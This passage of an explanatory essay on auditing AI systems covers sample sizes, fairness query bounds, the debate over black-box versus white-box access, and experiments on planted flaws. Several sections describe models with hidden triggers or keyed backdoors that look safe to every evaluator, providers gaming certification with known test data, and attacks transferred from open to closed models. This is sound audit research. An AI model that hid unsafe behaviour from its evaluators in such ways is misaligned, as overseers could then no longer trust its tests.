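The operator holds the key k and can still compute every answer in advance, so the lottery should apply the function to a public value that appears only after ticket sales close. The operator then cannot know the result while tickets are on sale, and cannot change it afterwards because no other answer has a valid proof. Someone who learns the public value early cannot compute the result without k. To cheat, the operator would have to work with someone who can predict or control the public value.

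### Running a black-box audit

Many audits look for failures that queries can reveal. For example, an auditor might have to assess a chatbot that tells customers how large a refund they are due.

1. State a claim that answers can contradict. "The chatbot quotes a wrong amount in at most 0.1% of conversations" is such a claim, while "the chatbot is reliable" is too vague to test.
2. Fix the input distribution. The auditor might sample at random from all refund requests of the past three months.
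3. Choose the tolerable failure rate and the confidence level, here 0.1% and 95%.
4. Compute the sample size. By the formula in the previous section, 3,000 conversations without a failure are enough.
5. Report what the sample did not cover. Here that includes failures rarer than 0.1%, customers unlike those of the past three months, and later versions of the chatbot.

The auditor should also consider how often a good system would fail the audit. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% limit, would make at least one mistake in 3,000 conversations about 45% of the time. If the auditor instead samples 10,000 conversations and allows up to four mistakes, this chatbot passes about 95% of the time, while a chatbot at the limit passes only 3% of the time.

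The provider must not see the test data before finalising the model. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who knows the data can obtain a certificate for a model that performs far worse on fresh data, in one case with 30% accuracy instead of 99%. They propose testing on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The provider can commit to the model before the auditor draws the sample. The commitment also lets customers check that the provider is still using the audited model.

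Querying works best for claims about averages. Couteau and colleagues show that accuracy, the rate of harmful answers, differences between groups, and average robustness to random changes in the input each reduce to one or a few averages.

| Claim | What queries can establish |
|---|---|
| The error rate on a given population is at most 1% | A bound with a stated confidence |
| Two groups get loans at similar rates | A bound, if the sample contains enough members of both groups |
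| Small random changes to the input rarely alter the answer | A bound for the chosen distribution of changes |
| No input produces a certain behaviour | A counterexample, or a bound on how common the behaviour is |
| Nobody can predict the results | Only that simple methods of prediction fail |

Feng and Stiller likewise treat finding a leak, bounding the fraction of leaks, and certifying that there are none as separate problems. A sample with no leaks helps only with bounding the fraction.

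### Bounds on black-box safety evaluation

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong an evaluator can be when dangerous inputs are rarer in testing than in use. One example is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and bought by someone in a snowy region. Let ε be the probability of a triggering input, such as snow, in the test distribution, and let δ be its probability in use. L is the difference in average loss between triggering and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

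The theorem compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggering inputs. For an evaluator who draws m random test inputs and does not know the distribution in use, the expected error in estimating the risk, for at least one of the two models, is at least

(δL/4)·(1 − ε)^m

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the probability that the sample contains no triggering input, in which case the two models give the same answers. For example, if ε is one in a million, δ = 0.1 and L = 1, the true risks of the two models differ by ten percentage points, and the expected error after 10,000 tests is still at least 2.5 points. An evaluator who thinks to test the car in snow avoids the problem.

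For an evaluator who chooses inputs adaptively, Srivastava selects the triggering inputs by a random hash function, so that each query hits one with probability ε however the evaluator chooses it. The worst-case expected error is then at least

(εL/4)·(1 − mε)

This bound is much smaller because randomly chosen triggers are, on average, just as rare in use as in testing. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 queries, the bound is about 0.02 percentage points.

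A trapdoor one-way function is a one-way function that becomes easy to invert with a secret. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but Srivastava also proves that, if they do, a model can behave unsafely on every input it receives in use while every efficient evaluator without the secret finds it safe. This assumes that the evaluator cannot compute the secret function the model uses.

A further theorem gives the evaluator access to the model's internals through a probe, which guesses whether an input has triggered the unsafe behaviour. The probe's quality γ is the fraction of triggering inputs it recognises plus the fraction of other inputs it clears, minus 1. To estimate the risk to within r with failure probability η, the theorem asks for

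18·ln(12/η)/(γ²r²)

samples from the distribution in use, and as many from the test distribution. For γ = 0.8 and r = η = 0.05, that is about 62,000 of each.

This theorem is weak evidence for internal access. An evaluator who can score the model's answers on inputs from actual use can reach the same accuracy with only about 740 of those inputs and no probe. The theorem's proof also treats every test sample as informative about the loss on triggering inputs, although by assumption very few test samples trigger the behaviour.

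### Query bounds for fairness audits

A common measure of fairness is demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which two groups get a favourable decision. Auditors often measure it on a fixed set of records. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, ask how much a company could change its model after the audit without contradicting any answer it gave. If the auditor checks B records, the gap can still grow by at least

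(N − B)/s_max

where N is the number of records on which a different decision would widen the gap, and s_max is the size of the larger group.

For example, suppose the model approves 600 of the 1,000 people in the favoured group and 550 of the 1,000 in the other, a gap of five percentage points. Approving the 400 rejected members of the favoured group and rejecting the 550 approved members of the other would widen the gap, so N = 950. After an audit of 500 records, the gap can still grow by 45 points, to 50.

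The theorem assumes that the company can deploy any model that agrees with the audited answers. In tests with logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found that the changes were smaller than the bound allows, because these models cannot change each decision independently. A commitment removes the problem in principle, since the company must then keep using the audited model.

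If the model is fixed, the number of queries depends on what kinds of model it might be. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, define the fairness gap among k groups as the largest difference between any two groups' average outputs. Their bounds use two measures of complexity. The star number s_k measures how easily a model in the class can change its behaviour on one comparison between groups while leaving others unchanged, and DS_k is a form of dimension. For accuracy ε and error probability δ, the auditor needs at least on the order of

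max{ ((1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ))·min(s_k, ⌊1/(2ε)⌋), (1 − 2ε − 2δ(1 − ε))·DS_k }

queries, where the factor before DS_k counts as zero if it is negative. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a large star number, the first term is about 47, ignoring constants.

Their algorithm uses at most n queries, where n is (DS_k + ln(4/δ))/ε, rounded up. If s_k is smaller than n, on the order of s_k·ln(en/s_k) + ln(2/δ) queries are enough. For model classes with a small star number, greater accuracy therefore requires few extra queries. But Verma and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no strategy beats uniform random sampling if the class of possible models is expressive enough.

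Choosing queries well can still greatly reduce the number an audit needs in practice. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) audits language models for bias in detecting hate speech and in inferring people's professions, using about a tenth of the queries that sampling methods need. The resulting bounds apply only to the chosen fairness measure, the audit distribution and the model at the time of the audit.

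### How likely hidden failures are

A proof that undetectable failures can exist does not show that a given system has one. Srivastava makes this point about his own bounds, which concern the worst possible models rather than typical trained ones.

Suppose a fraction p of similar systems have a fault that affects a fraction r of inputs, and the rest have none. After m random queries without a failure, the probability that this system has the fault is

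p(1 − r)^m / (p(1 − r)^m + 1 − p)

If p = 1% and r = 0.001, then 3,000 clean queries reduce this probability to 0.05%. If r is one in a billion, the probability stays at 1%. For such rare faults, the auditor's conclusion depends almost entirely on p, which the auditor has to estimate from knowledge of how people build and train these systems.

A trained model probably would not resemble a keyed function by accident, because developers train models to find patterns in examples, and a keyed function is designed so that its answers show no usable pattern. No efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function from examples, so training on its answers would not reproduce it. Trained models can still fail in rare cases, such as the car in the snow, because of a gap in training and testing rather than a secret key.

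Experiments with planted flaws suggest that querying is good at finding broad faults. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. One kind of flaw made a model underestimate the risk for 6% to 13% of patients, and another reversed the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, seeing only its predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written specifically for these kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws.

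Access to the weights made little difference. For the two unaltered neural networks, the written descriptions explained 95.1% of the variation in the model's output when GPT-6 Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't. However, of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their test. Most of these were real features of the model but too small to count, and 15% of the 1,089 were not in the model at all. These results provide little evidence about rare failures, because a flaw that affects 6% of patients shows up in about one random query in 17.

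*AuditBench* (2026) compared tools for auditing language models on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Black-box tools with good supporting software did best overall, though tools that read the model's internals helped on some models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits of medical models with planted biases succeeded more often when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Querying may therefore work less well on a model whose reasoning does not mention the behaviour.

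### The dispute over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors of advanced AI need more than queries. They distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities |
| White-box | Weights and internal activations, and the ability to retrain the model |
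| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and internal test results |

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" mainly argues that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss unusual failures. The paper also argues that black-box audits can mislead and cannot examine components separately, and that they give unreliable explanations and little help with fixing problems.

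Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, replied to each of these points in a post on the blog mathbabe, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). O'Neil's audits do not depend on invented inputs, because they use all the available historical data on how a system treated real people. O'Neil argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that whoever repairs the system should find the cause. An auditor who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, O'Neil does not care about its underlying reasoning.

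I would not read this as a disagreement about mathematics.

The two sides are mostly addressing different claims. Historical records are the right sample for measuring how a system treats a known population on average, and O'Neil's method can support a firm conclusion about that. But these records cover only past use, so they cannot show what a general-purpose model would do when a determined user looks for a harmful answer. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on that question.

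*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Documents describe what developers intended, while queries provide evidence about the system itself.

### What code, weights and records add

An auditor who read the lottery's source code would see immediately that the draws come from a keyed function, and could ask who holds the key. But the auditor could not tell from the code whether someone has copied the key, or whether the machine runs that code.

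An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would most increase the likelihood of a harmful output, instead of searching by trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models were found by running this calculation on an open model and then using the result on the closed one. An auditor with the weights can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a harmful ability that developers tried to remove comes back.

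Internal activations can provide evidence that a model lacks a behavior. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. Queries can only show whether it does so in the cases tested. If no classifier could detect the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activations, that would be stronger evidence that its answers do not depend on the user's politics.

Training records reveal causes of a system's behavior that queries can miss, such as unrepresentative data or test questions that the developer also used in training. Internal test results help auditors focus on what the developer has not tested.

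Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors either run their tools through an interface that never releases the weights or work at the developer's site, as nuclear inspectors do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes levels of auditing in which greater access supports more confident conclusions. The lowest level takes a few weeks and relies mainly on queries, the next takes months and adds partial internal access and staff interviews, and a higher one involves years of oversight with white-box access.

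EU market surveillance authorities can obtain the source code of a high-risk AI system only as a last resort. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the code must be necessary for judging whether the system complies, and testing and audits based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

### Letting the owner do most of the work

An auditor can also ask the owner for help without trusting the owner. Couteau and colleagues consider an owner who claims that a model has a given average, such as an error rate of 5%. The auditor should accept if the true rate is within ε_c of the claim and reject if it is more than ε_f away. The gap between these tolerances is g = ε_f − ε_c. Without help, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations. With help, the auditor needs O(1/g) evaluations and the owner performs O(1/g²).

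Suppose ε_c is 0.5 percentage points and ε_f is 1.5, so g = 0.01. A simple version of the method works as follows:

1. The auditor draws 40,000 random inputs, and the owner reports whether the model is right or wrong on each.
2. The auditor checks that the reported error rate is within 0.75 points of 5%.
3. The auditor evaluates 600 of the inputs, chosen at random after the owner has reported, and rejects if any result differs from the report.

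If the true error rate is 6.5% or more, the rate in the sample will usually be at least 6.25%. To pass the second step, the owner can report an error rate of at most 5.75%, so at least 0.5% of the reports must be false. The auditor evaluates 600 inputs instead of 40,000, and the probability that these checks miss every false report is about 5%.

If the inputs come from a real population, the saving applies only to evaluations, and the auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² inputs. If a public program generates the inputs, the auditor needs to generate only O(1/g). A public random value, chosen after the owner has fixed the model, can then select a single test set. The owner runs the model on this set once, and any number of auditors can check the results. But the certificate then covers only generated inputs. If the probability of any event differs by at most τ between generated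 and real inputs, the error rate may also differ by up to τ, and the method does not measure τ.

The owner and the auditor may also score the same answer differently, especially if people do the scoring. Couteau and colleagues' method for this case requires the gap g to be more than twice the average disagreement. If two graders disagree on 0.2% of answers and g is 1%, both sides need about 2.8 times as many evaluations. If they disagree on 2%, the method can check a claim only if g is above four percentage points.

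The owner's help does not make it easier to rule out rare behaviour. An honest owner can point to a failure, but a dishonest one will report that there are none. If a failure occurs on one input in a million, the auditor still has to check on the order of a million inputs to catch the false report.
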